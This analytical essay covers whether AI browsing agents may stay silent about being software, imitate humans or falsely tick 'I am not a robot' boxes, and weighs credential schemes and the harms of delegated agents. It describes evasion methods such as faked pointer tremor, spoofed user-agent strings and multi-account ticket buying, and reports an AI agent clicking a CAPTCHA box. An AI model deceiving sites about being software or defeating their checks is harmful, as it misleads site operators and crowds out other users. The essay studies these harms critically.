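However, a site can't always turn silence into a lie by publishing a rule. If a café put up a notice saying that anyone who enters is declaring that they aren't a journalist, a journalist who came in for coffee wouldn't be lying. Walking through the green channel at customs counts as a declaration because travellers know what it means. By Amazon's account, Perplexity knew what Amazon required, but most Comet users have probably never read the Conditions of Use. The charge of misleading Amazon is therefore stronger against Perplexity than against its customers.

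An "I am not a robot" box states the claim outright, so its meaning doesn't depend on any such convention. The history of user-agent strings therefore doesn't justify a false tick. Vivaldi uses Chrome's name to keep sites from misjudging what the browser can do, whereas an agent that ticks the box keeps the site from detecting that it is automated.

### Silence, imitation and falsehood

An agent is silent if it uses a site without volunteering that it is software. Loosemore, who runs a website that gives British bin-collection dates, had a friend ask Muse to look one up. The site offers two interfaces for software, but Muse used the ordinary pages and didn't identify itself as software. This was a single trial, and nobody asked Muse what it was.

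Imitation means adding something to an agent so that the site will take it for a person. Clicking buttons doesn't count, because an agent has to click them to use the site, though Rescorla suspects that such clicking is most of what Amazon means by posing as a customer. One test is whether the feature would be useful if no site were looking for agents. A fake tremor in the pointer's movement wouldn't be. Google and Reddit allege clearer examples in their lawsuits against SerpApi, which sells scraping services, including fake user-agent strings and borrowed connections that make its traffic look like ordinary users'.

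A falsehood is an untrue answer to a question about automation, such as a tick in the "I am not a robot" box. The four grounds treat these kinds of conduct differently:

| Ground | Silence | Imitation | Falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's consent | Wrong if the owner requires agents to identify themselves | Wrong if the owner requires this or admits only people | Wrong if the owner makes the answer a condition of entry |
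| The site's risks | Wrong where an agent changes the site's costs, as at a checkout | Wrong in the same places, and worse because it defeats the site's own checks | Wrong in the same places |
| Other users | Wrong where people expect to deal with people | Wrong there, and may lead to stricter gates elsewhere | Wrong there, and may lead to stricter gates elsewhere |
| The false answer itself | Not wrong | Disputed | Wrong on any site |

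The objection to false answers applies on every site, but not to an agent that stays silent while the site scores it in the background. Whether it applies to imitating a human depends on why lying is wrong. If lying is wrong because it asserts something untrue, the objection doesn't cover a fake hand tremor, which asserts nothing. It is more convincing to say that lying is wrong because it deliberately gives someone a false belief, which makes the tremor as bad as ticking "I'm not a robot". A company that trained its agent to fake hand movements would be trying to make the site's operator believe the same false claim.

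For the running shoes, the duty to disclose automation unasked rests mainly on the shop's risks and any condition the shop has set. Stating that the visitor is software would only partly address those risks, since a thief's program could truthfully make the same statement. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, raises this problem in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). He asks "who or what is really on the other end" when an agent starts a transaction, and how anyone could confirm it.

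## The case for declared agents with proof of the user behind them

Under declared delegation, an agent tells a shop that it is software and offers verifiable proof that a real person authorized it. An agent buying running shoes, for example, would leave the "I am not a robot" box unticked and present a credential instead. The shop would then decide whether to serve it based on the credential and the agent's behavior.

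In principle, this could satisfy both sides, because the shop would serve a real customer's agent and have accurate information about it. But much depends on what the credentials prove, and most now in use prove only part of what a shop would want to know.

### Wanted bots and unwanted humans

In April 2026 Cloudflare argued that "human or bot?" is the wrong question for site owners, who want to protect their data, control their costs and prevent abuse. Knowing whether a visitor is human doesn't settle any of this, because "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans". A search engine's crawler is usually welcome, while a person who posts abusive comments is not. Owners need to know more specific things, such as whether traffic is an attack, whether a crawler sends back enough readers to justify the load it creates, whether a customer would normally connect from a given country, and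 whether somebody is gaming the advertisements.

Cloudflare adds that gates have only ever detected the patterns people produce when they use keyboards, screens and browsers, and that these patterns have changed. Its examples are a chief executive whose browser summarizes the news, a fan who automates a ticket purchase because the sale opens at night, a visually impaired person who uses a screen reader, and a company that routes its employees' traffic through a security proxy. A gate tuned to one person with one browser and one mouse could misclassify all four.

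The claim that an assistant booking concert tickets doesn't differ meaningfully from a person booking them depends on dividing web traffic into two kinds. Some comes from large operators that send huge numbers of requests from known machines and lose little by identifying themselves. The rest comes from many separate sources that each make a few requests, and the people behind them reasonably expect anonymity. Cloudflare puts the fan and the fan's assistant in the second group, since each makes one booking and has the same need for privacy. The site should want to make things easy for both if they use it as intended.

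This argument is convincing on the site's load and the user's privacy, but weaker on the effect on other customers. A fan whose software buys a ticket the moment the sale opens puts no more load on the server than any other customer, but may take a seat from someone who was still typing. Cloudflare also accepts that publishers have a reason to care whether a visitor is a person or software. Assistants often fetch an article without displaying the page, so the publisher can't tell whether the text will go into one private summary or help train a model for a million users.

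If the difference between the fan and the assistant doesn't matter, it is hard to see why the assistant should have to declare itself. Cloudflare's preferred credentials for this kind of traffic show that a visitor has behaved well without revealing whether the visitor is a person or a program. That wouldn't satisfy the six banks, which want every party to a purchase to know when an agent is involved.

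### Decentralized, anonymous, accountable

According to Cloudflare, human-verification gates are hard to replace because a system that governs access can have only two of three properties at once. It can't be decentralized, anonymous and accountable. Cloudflare calls this the rate limit trilemma. In a decentralized system, people can take part without permission from a central body. In an accountable one, visitors who misbehave can't easily escape the consequences.

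The ordinary web is decentralized and anonymous. If a forum bans a troll, the troll can open a new account with a clean record five minutes later, and the forum has to spend more on defending itself.

"Log in with" buttons, which let people enter one site using an account they hold at another company, are decentralized and accountable. Banning a troll has more effect because the troll would need another account with that company to return. But the company learns which sites its customers visit.

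A system that is both anonymous and accountable probably needs somebody to make and enforce rules. At a polling station, officials cross each voter's name off a register and hand over an unmarked ballot paper. Nobody can vote twice or trace a vote, but everyone depends on the authority that keeps the register. Cloudflare knows of no widely deployed system that makes the same actor both anonymous and accountable online. The closest precedent it offers applies to websites rather than their visitors. Browsers check a site's certificate to confirm that they have reached the real site, and the organizations that issue certificates face consequences if they break the common rules.

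Cloudflare nevertheless hopes for a system that is decentralized, private and accountable. It calls decentralization mandatory on the open web, and admits that it doesn't yet fully know how to build such a system. Wanting all three is consistent if the properties come in degrees. A site that only needs to stop one visitor from making 10,000 requests can settle for weak accountability, which limits each visitor's requests without revealing who the visitor is.

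### Signing every request

Web Bot Auth is a protocol that lets a site check which operator, meaning the company or person running an agent, sent a request. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, describes the mechanism. For the running shoes, it would work like this:

1. The operator creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website.
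2. When the agent requests a page from the shop, the operator's software uses the private key to sign the request. The signature covers at least the shop's domain name, and comes with the times at which it was made and will expire.
3. The software adds three lines to the request: the signature, a description of what it covers, and the address of the public key.
4. The shop, or a company such as Cloudflare that handles the shop's traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature. Only someone with the private key could have made a valid one.
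5. The shop now knows whose agent this is, and can admit it, slow it down or block it.

Anyone can copy a user-agent string, so an agent that identifies itself only that way gives the shop little evidence of its identity. A signature is much harder to fake, but a thief who copies a signed request might send it again before it expires. The draft standard recommends an expiry time of no more than 24 hours, and Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it doesn't check for repeated requests. Unless the agent takes an extra step, the signature also doesn't cover the contents of a form, such as the size and number of shoes in an order. If someone steals the private key, the operator can only remove the matching public key from its website and wait for each shop to refresh its copy.

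Companies began using the protocol well before it had any official status. Cloudflare added signatures to its programme for approved bots in July 2025, more than a year before a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, adopted the draft in September 2026. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier and Major (2026) write that the protocol is meant to let servers verify the identity of automated clients "with confidence". Google, where Major works, is more cautious. It signs only some of its agent's requests, calls the system experimental and tells sites to keep relying mainly on IP address checks. In *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, Rijo (2026) reports that Meta began signing some of its Muse agent's requests around 12 October without announcing it, and that few carried a signature by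 the end of the month.

A signature proves who the operator is, but it doesn't stop the agent from making false statements. An operator could sign every request and still let its agent tick "I am not a robot". ChatGPT Agent clicked such a box in 2025. OpenAI signs that agent's requests, though it may not have been doing so at the time.

A signature also doesn't show whether the operator is acting for a customer or for itself. Cloudflare created a category of "signed agents" in August 2025 to mark this distinction. Lee's *The age of agents* contrasts GPTBot, which collects pages for OpenAI, with an agent that a user has told to find the best round-trip flight to New York. To qualify, an agent must generally take its directions from end users, run on a platform that signs its requests, and comply with Cloudflare's policy. Operators apply through a form. The first four signed agents were ChatGPT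 Agent, the payments company Block's open-source agent Goose, and two suppliers of remote browsers, Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

The evidence of a user is therefore Cloudflare's judgement about the service as a whole. Nothing in an individual request shows that a person asked for it. Browserbase also supplies browsers to other companies' AI applications, so its signature may identify the browser's supplier rather than the company whose model chose the shoes.

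Many people share one operator, so when one user misbehaves, a shop that sees only the operator's signature must either tolerate the abuse or block everyone. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) addresses this problem of intermediaries that hide the user. In *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, Rijo (2026) reported in November that sites can now use a "Hashed User ID" to act against a single account behind a shared agent. Hashing turns an account's name into a string of characters that stays the same but doesn't reveal the name, so a shop can recognize a troublesome account when it returns. This makes signed agents more useful to a shop, but the ID identifies an account, not a person, so an operator that lets one user open ten accounts would give that user ten identities.

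### Good standing without a name

Privacy Pass, by contrast, hides the visitor's identity even from sites that accept its tokens. An organization called the attester checks something about the visitor, such as whether the visitor has solved a challenge. An issuer that trusts the attester then signs a token, which the visitor's software stores and later presents to a site that trusts the issuer. The site learns that the visitor passed the check but can't connect the token to an earlier visit. Cloudflare has accepted these tokens since 2019 and now handles billions a day, mostly for services that conceal people's IP addresses.

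One way to do this is a blind signature, in which the issuer signs a number without seeing it. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and extra safeguards, but the idea is easier to follow with small ones. Suppose the issuer signs a number by raising it to the seventh power, dividing by 33 and keeping the remainder. Anyone can check a signature by cubing it, dividing by 33 and seeing whether the remainder is the original number.

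1. The visitor's software picks 5 as its token and 2 as a secret. It multiplies 5 by the cube of 2 to get 40, divides by 33, and sends the issuer the remainder, 7.
2. The issuer signs the 7. Seven to the seventh power is 823,543, which leaves a remainder of 28 when divided by 33, so the issuer sends back 28.
3. The software divides 28 by its secret, 2, and gets 14. This is a valid signature on 5.
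4. The software gives the site 5 and 14. The cube of 14 is 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5, so the site accepts the token and makes a note of it to prevent anyone from using it again.

The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, and the site has seen only 5 and 14. Even if they compare records, they can't tell which request produced the token, because other tokens, such as 13 with a secret of 4, would also have produced 7. An outsider could easily forge signatures in this small example, but nobody knows a practical way to do it with large enough numbers.

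A token shows that somebody or something passed a check, but not that a person is present now. A shopper could solve a puzzle in the morning and let an agent use the tokens in the afternoon, which wouldn't be dishonest if the site understood a token to mean only that the visitor had passed a check. A token is also only as reliable as the check behind it, so if programs can solve the puzzle, they can collect tokens.

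Tokens limit volume because each one works once, but an issuer can't cancel tokens it has already given out. If a visitor gets 100 tokens and starts to overload a site after using two, the other 98 still work. Sites also can't tell an issuer that its tokens came from bad visitors, which makes it hard for a new issuer to earn trust.

Cloudflare is helping to develop two successors. Anonymous Rate-Limit Credentials are meant to let a visitor contact an issuer once and then prove on many separate visits that they haven't exceeded a limit. Anonymous Credit Tokens let a visitor prove a good history with a service without revealing which past visitor they are. A ticket site could use such credentials to cap each holder's searches, whether the holder searches by hand or sends an agent. Like caps on accounts, these caps would work only if the issuer is careful about handing out credentials.

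The cryptography hides only the link between tokens. Cloudflare acknowledges that a site may still recognize a visitor from an IP address, a cookie, an account or the timing of visits. The person buying running shoes gives up anonymity at the checkout by entering a name and delivery address. Anonymous credentials are more useful earlier, when the agent is comparing prices at ten shops and will buy from only one.

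### Permission from the customer

Neither a signature nor an anonymous token shows what the user allowed the agent to do. The Personal Agent Protocol, or "Poppy", is meant to show this. Sierra, which makes AI agents for businesses, announced it with Meta on 6 October 2026. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) lists Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart as the other companies developing it.

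The specification has been published in full. Sierra and Meta released draft 0.1 on 9 October, and the protocol went through four drafts in a month (Lane, 2026, *Poppy Arrived Through The Platforms*). Version 1.0 followed in mid-November, according to a post on a Korean forum for software developers (Park, 2026, *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개*).

Personal Agent Protocol, the project's official site, describes the current situation as all or nothing. A company either blocks an agent or lets it sign in as the customer, with the power to do whatever the customer can. The protocol is supposed to provide steps in between. A hotel might let any agent search for rooms, show reservations only after the guest signs in, and require the guest's approval before an agent books. For the running shoes, a visit would go roughly as follows:

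1. The agent reads a file called poppy.json at a fixed address on the shop's website. The file explains how to sign in and whether to use the shop's web pages, its data interface or its own AI agent.
2. The agent identifies itself with its own keys and starts a session as a guest. This might be enough to check whether the shoes are in stock.
3. If the agent needs the shopper's account, the shopper signs in on the shop's own page and chooses which permissions to grant. The agent doesn't see the password, although a shop may also choose to let agents sign in with one.
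4. The shop gives the agent a token tied to those permissions. If the agent goes on to browse the shop's ordinary pages, its browser proves which session it belongs to, and the same permissions apply.
5. The permissions last until the shopper or the shop withdraws them.

The first draft offered customers only two levels of access, to read or to make changes. An example in version 1.0 has separate permissions for seeing orders, for changing them, and for saved addresses, and it includes a warning that changes to an order may be irreversible.

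An agent that follows the protocol discloses which agent it is and, once the customer has signed in, whose account it is using. In a conversation with the company, each side also says whether a person or an AI is speaking. These disclosures come close to what the six banks ask for. *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) explains that the agent gives each company a different user ID, so the company doesn't learn who the customer is elsewhere.

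A customer who lets an agent change bookings hasn't thereby agreed to any particular booking. The airline whose customer asked for a flight to Madrid after 6pm could confirm that the agent had permission to book and still not know whether the customer wanted the 5pm flight. Charles's software, written for the first draft, addresses this with an extension called Operations. The company proposes a specific action, the person approves that exact version, and the company carries it out no more than once. A shop might propose one pair of shoes in a certain size for $89, and would need a new approval if it changed the price. But Park reports that signed approvals, and payments tied to them, were still only planned features when version 1.0 appeared. Until they arrive, a shop may find it hard to prove to a bank that the customer agreed.

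Sierra added 35 design partners to its Personal Agent Protocol on 9 October, including OpenAI, Cloudflare, Mastercard and Visa, and more than 100 companies had signed up by mid-November. poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent tracker, noted in October that the announcements did not name Anthropic, Google or Amazon. Amazon's absence is significant because it has gone to court over agents that don't identify themselves. Some partners, including Stripe and Shopify, had already joined a rival protocol from Visa, according to Dina's *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (2026).

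Use of the protocol is at an earlier stage than the list of partners suggests. Sierra says that every Shopify store publishes the file automatically and that Muse looks for it on every site it visits. But when Park checked three Shopify stores and the financial company Mercury on 17 November, all four files followed draft 0.4, so an agent built only for the incompatible version 1.0 couldn't have used them. Mercury lets agents check balances and request transfers, which it sends only after they pass the account's normal approval rules. Turkish Airlines lets an agent retrieve a booking with just a reference number and a surname, which is convenient but weak evidence that the passenger sent the agent.

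### Four facts a shop might want proved

A shop deciding whether to serve an agent might want to know who operates it, whether it has a real user, whether that user agreed to this particular act, and whether the user is staying within a reasonable volume, but no single credential covers all four.

| Credential | Operator | Existence of a user | Consent to this act | Limit on volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
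| Web Bot Auth signature | Proved | Not proved | Not proved | Only for the operator as a whole |
| Cloudflare signed agent | Proved | Vouched for by Cloudflare for the whole service | Not proved | Only for the operator as a whole |
| Signed agent with a hashed user ID | Proved | An account, on the operator's word | Not proved | For each account |
| Privacy Pass token | Hidden | Only that someone or something passed a check | Not proved | One use per token |
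| Rate-limit credential or credit token | Hidden | Depends on the issuer's check | Not proved | For each credential |
| Personal Agent Protocol, guest | Proved | Not proved | Not proved | Only for the agent as a whole |
| Personal Agent Protocol, signed in | Proved | An account with the company | Consent to a kind of act | For each account |
| The same, with approval of each action | Proved | An account with the company | Proved if the shop can trust the approval | For each account |

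The entries about users are the weakest. Bots open accounts too, so an account is evidence of a person only if the company that issued it checked that a person was behind it. Consent has a similar weakness, because whoever controls the account can give it.

*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for managers of public services and businesses, recommends that a service first check the operator's signature, then check that the person's permission covers the exact action and is still valid. The service should then apply its own limits, such as a spending cap and a new confirmation from the person before any unusual or irreversible action. Loosemore includes these limits because a hijacked agent won't respect its permission, and some agents will arrive through the customer's ordinary browser with no signature or proof of permission. The person should also get a receipt and a way to challenge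 the result.

This is the most practical form of the third view, because the shop doesn't have to detect every agent. An email asking the shopper to confirm an order for twelve pairs of shoes would catch the mistake whether an agent or the shopper had made it. Having to confirm orders removes some of the convenience that made people want agents. A shopper who has to approve every purchase still saves the time spent searching, but someone who wanted groceries to arrive without having to think about them benefits less.

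### Anonymity, gatekeepers and small developers

People can, to some extent, read websites without saying who they are. Credentials that tie each agent to a user could end this. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, points out that an agent's requests may also reveal more than ordinary browsing does. For example, a traveller might ask an agent to find a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their current employer finding out. That request reveals much more about the traveller than a list of the airline sites they visited.

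Flanagan warns that information exchanged to establish trust could let companies link one person's activities across many sites. She proposes separating authority from identity, since a service can often confirm that an agent has permission to do something without learning who gave it. Different user IDs for different companies also help, as do anonymous tokens. Separate IDs don't fully remove the danger, because two shops that both have the customer's delivery address can use it to match their records. Separate IDs also don't stop the agent's operator from seeing the whole errand at every shop.

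Cloudflare replies that refusing to build credentials won't preserve anonymity. Sites already identify visitors by collecting details about their browsers and connections, usually without their knowledge, and sites that can't control automated traffic may start requiring an account to view anything. A credential at least lets users see what a site is asking for and refuse. This is a reasonable argument for anonymous credentials, but a poor one for requiring a signature and a login from an agent that is only reading a page. Cloudflare also sells tools for managing bots, so it has a commercial interest in sites checking their visitors.

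The gatekeeper objection, which Cloudflare raises against its own proposal, is that whoever issues or recognizes credentials can decide who gets to use the web. A system that now lets people prove they solved a challenge could later require proof that they own an approved device, which would shut out people with older devices, or that they have an Apple or Google account, which would shut out people who use neither. The test Cloudflare proposes is whether anyone, anywhere, can build their own device and browser, use any operating system and still reach the web. It says "we should stop" if approval from particular manufacturers becomes the only signal that works.

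Cloudflare's position makes the test harder to pass. Anyone can publish a key for Web Bot Auth, but operators have to register with Cloudflare before it treats their traffic as verified, and that affects a large share of the web. An operator that Cloudflare turned down could still ask each site to check its signature directly, but few small shops would know how to do that.

In *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, Neely (2026) raises a similar worry about Poppy. Neely, a consultant who prefers an open standard to a dozen private ones, expects the money to go to whoever sets the default permissions and sees the sessions. Most customers will accept the defaults. A company that sees sessions at many shops could learn what people want and how much they will pay, then use this to target advertising or charge some of them more. The protocol's defenders can answer that its licence lets anyone use it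 and that each business decides what to offer. Shops therefore don't have to accept Sierra's terms, but shoppers still can't tell from this how Meta will use the information Muse collects while acting for them.

Signatures create a different problem for small developers. A student who writes a shopping agent and runs it on a laptop is both its operator and its only user, so a signature that identifies the operator also identifies the student. Loosemore's rule of "no signature, no entry" would force the student to either give up anonymity or go back to the human route. It would also affect people who study or archive public pages. In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Noble (2026) calls automated access to public information a central value of a free and open internet.

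Getting shops to accept a declared agent is harder than writing the software. Charles's company released free tools for Poppy three days after the first draft appeared, and a key for Web Bot Auth needs little more than a website to publish it on. But under Poppy, each company decides which agents to allow, and a busy shop will probably approve Muse and ChatGPT long before it considers a student's project. Open-source software can be approved, as Goose was, but Goose had Block's backing.

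A shop could avoid much of this by requiring less proof when less is at stake. It could let any agent look at shoes, with a modest limit on requests, require the customer to sign in before showing past orders, and ask for the customer's approval before taking money. The student's agent could then buy shoes without a large company vouching for it, provided the shop let unknown agents buy this way.

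## Whether a real user removes the harm of spam, scalping and scraping

Having a real user behind an agent changes little when the harm comes from what the user wants, or from many modest errands at once. This limits the delegated-human argument, which rests on the factual claim that a real user with a modest errand removes the harms gates are meant to prevent.

### Job applications from real people

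Hiring offers the clearest recent evidence on spam. For about $20, a job seeker can buy an AI tool that applies automatically to every job advertised through Greenhouse, a company that makes recruiting software. Greenhouse's chief executive, Daniel Chait, says in Royle's *CEO of the top-rated hiring platform says the job market is so bad* (2026) that an average opening on the platform attracts about 254 applicants, and that employers often get hundreds or thousands of applications within a day or two. Many of the applications look alike, so employers struggle to pick out the people who want the job.

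Most of the senders are genuine. About 10% of applications on Workable, another recruiting platform, come through AI mass-apply tools, according to the company's *The Rise of AI-Assisted Job Applications*. Its chief executive, Nikos Moraitakis, says "the vast majority are real people with real resumes" and warns employers against blocking them all. These applicants chose the tool, have every right to apply for jobs, and are accountable in that they will answer if an employer phones, but recruiters still struggle to cope.

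If a recruiter needs one minute to reject an unsuitable application, a job seeker whose software applies for 1,000 jobs overnight uses up nearly 17 hours of recruiters' time. The job seeker spends $20 and a few minutes. Filling in the same forms by hand, at ten minutes each, would take almost a week without sleep. That effort used to make applicants selective, so an application was some evidence of interest.

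Mass job applications do harm through their volume. An employer who advertises a job has asked for applications, so no single one is unwelcome in the way an ad for fake pills would be. Defenders of agents can argue that they only support errands a user could have done by hand, which excludes sending 1,000 applications in a night. But no single employer can apply this limit, because each of the 1,000 employers receives only one innocent-looking application from a real person.

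A flood can also build up without anyone exceeding the limit. If agents make it easy for every job seeker to send 15 applications a week instead of five, employers get three times as many, even though each applicant could have written all 15 by hand. Something like this may be happening. Recruiters process about 291 applications per hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021, according to figures from the recruiting firm Ashby in Axios' *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn't* (2026).

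AI probably accounts for only part of that increase. LinkedIn's chief executive says job seekers send 30% more applications than before the pandemic (Burleigh, *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*, 2026), and a 30% rise can't by itself nearly triple the number per hire. Applications per hire also go up when employers hire fewer people. *AI sludge has entered the job search* (The Star, 2025) gives more direct evidence that agents contribute. It reports that by June 2025 LinkedIn was receiving 11,000 applications a minute, over 45% more than a year earlier, and that some applicants were paying for agents that found jobs and applied without further help.

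Some of the harm falls on other applicants. In New Zealand, 44% of workers told the employment software company Employment Hero that an employer had stopped replying to them during a job search. One of the company's managers partly blames the number of applications, as Edmunds (2026) reported in *Applicants 'ghosted' as AI floods job market*. A carefully written application may go unread because other people used software to send so many.

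The delegated-human argument is stronger for a single dishonest post. If a café owner has an agent write one false review of a rival, the review harms the rival even though a real person authorized it. But the harm comes from her dishonesty. She could have passed the gate and typed the review herself, so blocking her agent would protect the rival only if she wouldn't make that effort.

### A "specialized browser" for ticket brokers

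In 2007 RMG Technologies, a Pittsburgh company, supplied software that searched Ticketmaster's website and let users, many of them ticket brokers, buy tickets by the dozen. RMG said it simply "provides a specialized browser for ticket brokers", according to FlopEJoe's Slashdot post *Ticketmaster Claims Hacking Over Ticket Resale Site*. Nearly two decades later, Perplexity's lawyers compared its Comet browser to Safari.

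Ticketmaster's terms of use barred robots and allowed no more than one request every three seconds, according to LexPlug's *Ticketmaster L.L.C. v. RMG Technologies, Inc*. The site also had a CAPTCHA. In October 2007, Judge Audrey Collins ordered RMG to stop supplying the software, even if that put it out of business, Schuman (2007) reported in *Ticket Brokers Busted*. The order was a preliminary injunction, which applies while a case continues. She found that Ticketmaster would probably win on copyright, and that the CAPTCHA was probably protected by a federal law against bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, according to internetcases' *Court finds CAPTCHA likely protectible under DMCA*.

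Eric Goldman, who teaches Ticketmaster's case against RMG in a course on internet law, says the facts are still unclear. In a comment published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), he says he has always understood that the brokers ran the software themselves. RMG helped by relaying their requests through many IP addresses, which made the requests harder to block. He also wonders whether, under the reasoning that favoured Perplexity in August 2026, Ticketmaster could have sued only the brokers.

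If Goldman is right about who ran the software, an identifiable person requested and paid for every purchase. Fans still found the best seats gone and had to pay a broker more for them. The brokers did harm by buying in bulk to resell, and knowing their names would not have left more tickets for fans.

A fan could have used the same program to buy two tickets. Defenders of agents can therefore argue that RMG's customers were wrong to buy so many tickets, and that Ticketmaster should have limited the number of purchases rather than the use of software. US law has since moved some way in that direction.

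### Forty-nine accounts and a six-ticket limit

The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 (BOTS Act), a US federal law, forbids anyone to "circumvent a security measure, access control system, or other technological control or measure" that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted ticket limits or its rules about who buys first. This ban doesn't mention bots, so someone who gets round a ticket limit by hand could break it. A fan whose agent buys two tickets without bypassing any of these controls does not break it.

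In August 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued the Maryland ticket broker Key Investment Group under the BOTS Act. The suit was only the second time anyone had enforced the law, according to *FTC Files BOTS Act Suit Against Key Investment Group* (Moderelli, 2025). The FTC alleges that the company bought at least 379,776 tickets from Ticketmaster in just over a year for nearly $57 million, and resold some of them for about $64 million.

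Ticketmaster tried to enforce the ticket limit for each customer by checking accounts, credit cards and IP addresses, and sometimes by sending a code to a phone. The FTC says Key Investment Group got around these checks by using thousands of accounts, some fictitious and some bought from other people, and thousands of card numbers. According to the FTC, the company also disguised its IP addresses and received the codes on SIM boxes, devices that hold many phone SIM cards at once.

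The company allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert, which had a six-ticket limit. That averages 5.6 tickets per account, so someone checking each account separately might have found nothing wrong.

Key Investment Group denies breaking the law. It says that human users bought its tickets with digital tools and that it never used bots, Pollstar reported. If that is true, a perfect test for humans would have let all its buyers through. The case would then be good evidence both for the defenders' view that websites are testing for the wrong thing and that a visit can do harm even when a real person is behind it.

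Key Investment Group also accuses the FTC of applying ticket limits to a whole company instead of each individual, which it says would make nearly every Fortune 500 company a lawbreaker, according to Relix's *FTC Targets Secondary Ticketing Industry for BOTS Act Violations*. In its own lawsuit, filed a month before the FTC's, Key Investment Group (2025) denied that buying through several accounts counts as circumvention. Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC et al* (2025) shows that by November 2025 each side had asked the court to dismiss the other's case.

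Agents will make this dispute more common. Four family members, each with an account and an agent, could buy 24 tickets under a six-ticket limit, which is a lot but probably within the rules. If one of them controls all four agents and plans to resell 20 of the tickets, the purchases look the same to Ticketmaster.

A ticket limit also protects fans only if the seller wants to enforce it. In September 2025 the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent, Live Nation, for allegedly helping brokers get past Ticketmaster's own limits, according to Alston & Bird (2025). The FTC says an internal review found that five brokers controlled 6,345 accounts and 246,407 tickets, Inside Privacy reported. It also says Ticketmaster had warned internally of a "serious negative economic impact" if it enforced its limits more strictly, according to PYMNTS. These are allegations, but they are a reason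 to doubt that every gate on a ticket site exists to protect fans.

### Fans with agents and fans without

Delegated agents can do harm in a ticket sale even when nobody is scalping. Suppose a concert has 10,000 tickets and a firm limit of two per buyer, and 50,000 people each try to buy two, with no intention of reselling them. Only 5,000 can succeed, so if everyone buys by hand and luck decides who gets through, each person has a 10% chance.

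Suppose 4,000 of these fans send agents that always arrive first. The agents buy 8,000 tickets. That leaves 2,000 tickets, enough for 1,000 buyers, and 46,000 people trying to get them, so each person's chance of getting tickets drops to about 2.2%.

| Fans who use agents | Chance with an agent | Chance without one |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10% |
| 4,000 | 100% | 2.2% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 0% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 0% |
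| All 50,000 | 10% | – |

Every agent in this example meets the conditions of the delegated-human argument. It serves a real fan, uses one account and makes one purchase the fan could have made by hand. The other fans still lose more than three-quarters of their chance of buying, because the agents are faster than people. Cloudflare's claim that an assistant booking tickets doesn't differ meaningfully from a person is therefore wrong whenever a site sells scarce goods, such as limited-edition running shoes, to whoever comes first.

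A defender could reply that 5,000 buyers get in either way, so one fan's loss is another's gain. First-come sales have always favoured people with fast connections and free mornings, and an agent might give a nurse on the night shift a fair chance. That is true when few people have agents. But a fast connection only improves a buyer's odds, whereas the first 4,000 agents in this example are certain to get in.

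The advantage also doesn't last. Once 5,000 fans have agents, nobody else gets a ticket, so anyone who wants a ticket needs an agent too. When all 50,000 fans have agents, each fan's chance is back to 10%. If each paid $5 for the service, together they would have spent $250,000 for the same chance they started with, though they would have saved the time spent sitting at a screen.

A gate that reliably slowed agents down would have kept the chance at 10%, and people would only have had the trouble of passing it. So in this case a site has a good reason to stop even an agent running a small errand for an honest user, unless it has a better way to allocate the tickets.

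### One crawler and many shoppers

Large crawlers once did most scraping. According to PPC Land, HUMAN Security, which sells tools for detecting bots and managing agents, found that crawlers collecting training data made up 74% of the AI traffic it saw in December 2025, scrapers fetching pages in real time 24%, and agents 1.7%. Agent traffic has grown since Meta released Muse in September 2026. HUMAN saw 2.6 times as much of it in October as in September, and about eight times as much as in August (Rijo, 2026, *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*).

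In HUMAN's October figures, published in November, 85% of agents' requests went to product and search pages and 1.9% went to checkout. HUMAN Security reported similar shares for the previous year's Black Friday weekend, at 83.3% and a little over 2%. In *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*, Southern (2026) also pointed out how few of the requests went to checkout.

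The figures don't show that agents rarely buy from the shops they visit, because they are percentages of requests, not of visits. If an agent opened 50 pages and then made one checkout request, checkout would receive about 2% of its requests even if every visit ended in a sale. People also look at many more products than they buy. Many agents leave the payment to the user, who may come back and buy without the agent. HUMAN Security itself argues against blocking all agents, saying in an undated post that most of them act for real users and that every blocked request could lose the shop a sale.

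The figures do show where the load falls. Manic (2026) observes in *Businesses Treat Your AI Agent 3 Different Ways* that an agent does things its customer would not. Opening dozens of pages is an obvious example, because an agent doesn't get bored.

Suppose an online shop has 20,000 product pages. A crawler that copies the whole catalogue once a week makes 20,000 requests. In the same week, 5,000 customers send agents to compare shoes, and each agent opens 40 pages where a person would have opened eight. The agents make 200,000 requests, which is ten times as many as the crawler and 160,000 more than their users would have made by hand.

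The shop would probably still prefer the agents. If serving 1,000 pages costs the shop ten cents, the agents cost it $20 a week, which it could recover by selling a pair or two of shoes. The crawler costs only $2 but may be run for a competitor. Sites with nothing to sell are worse off, since a volunteer who runs a free site on a small server gets the same tenfold load and has no sales to pay for it.

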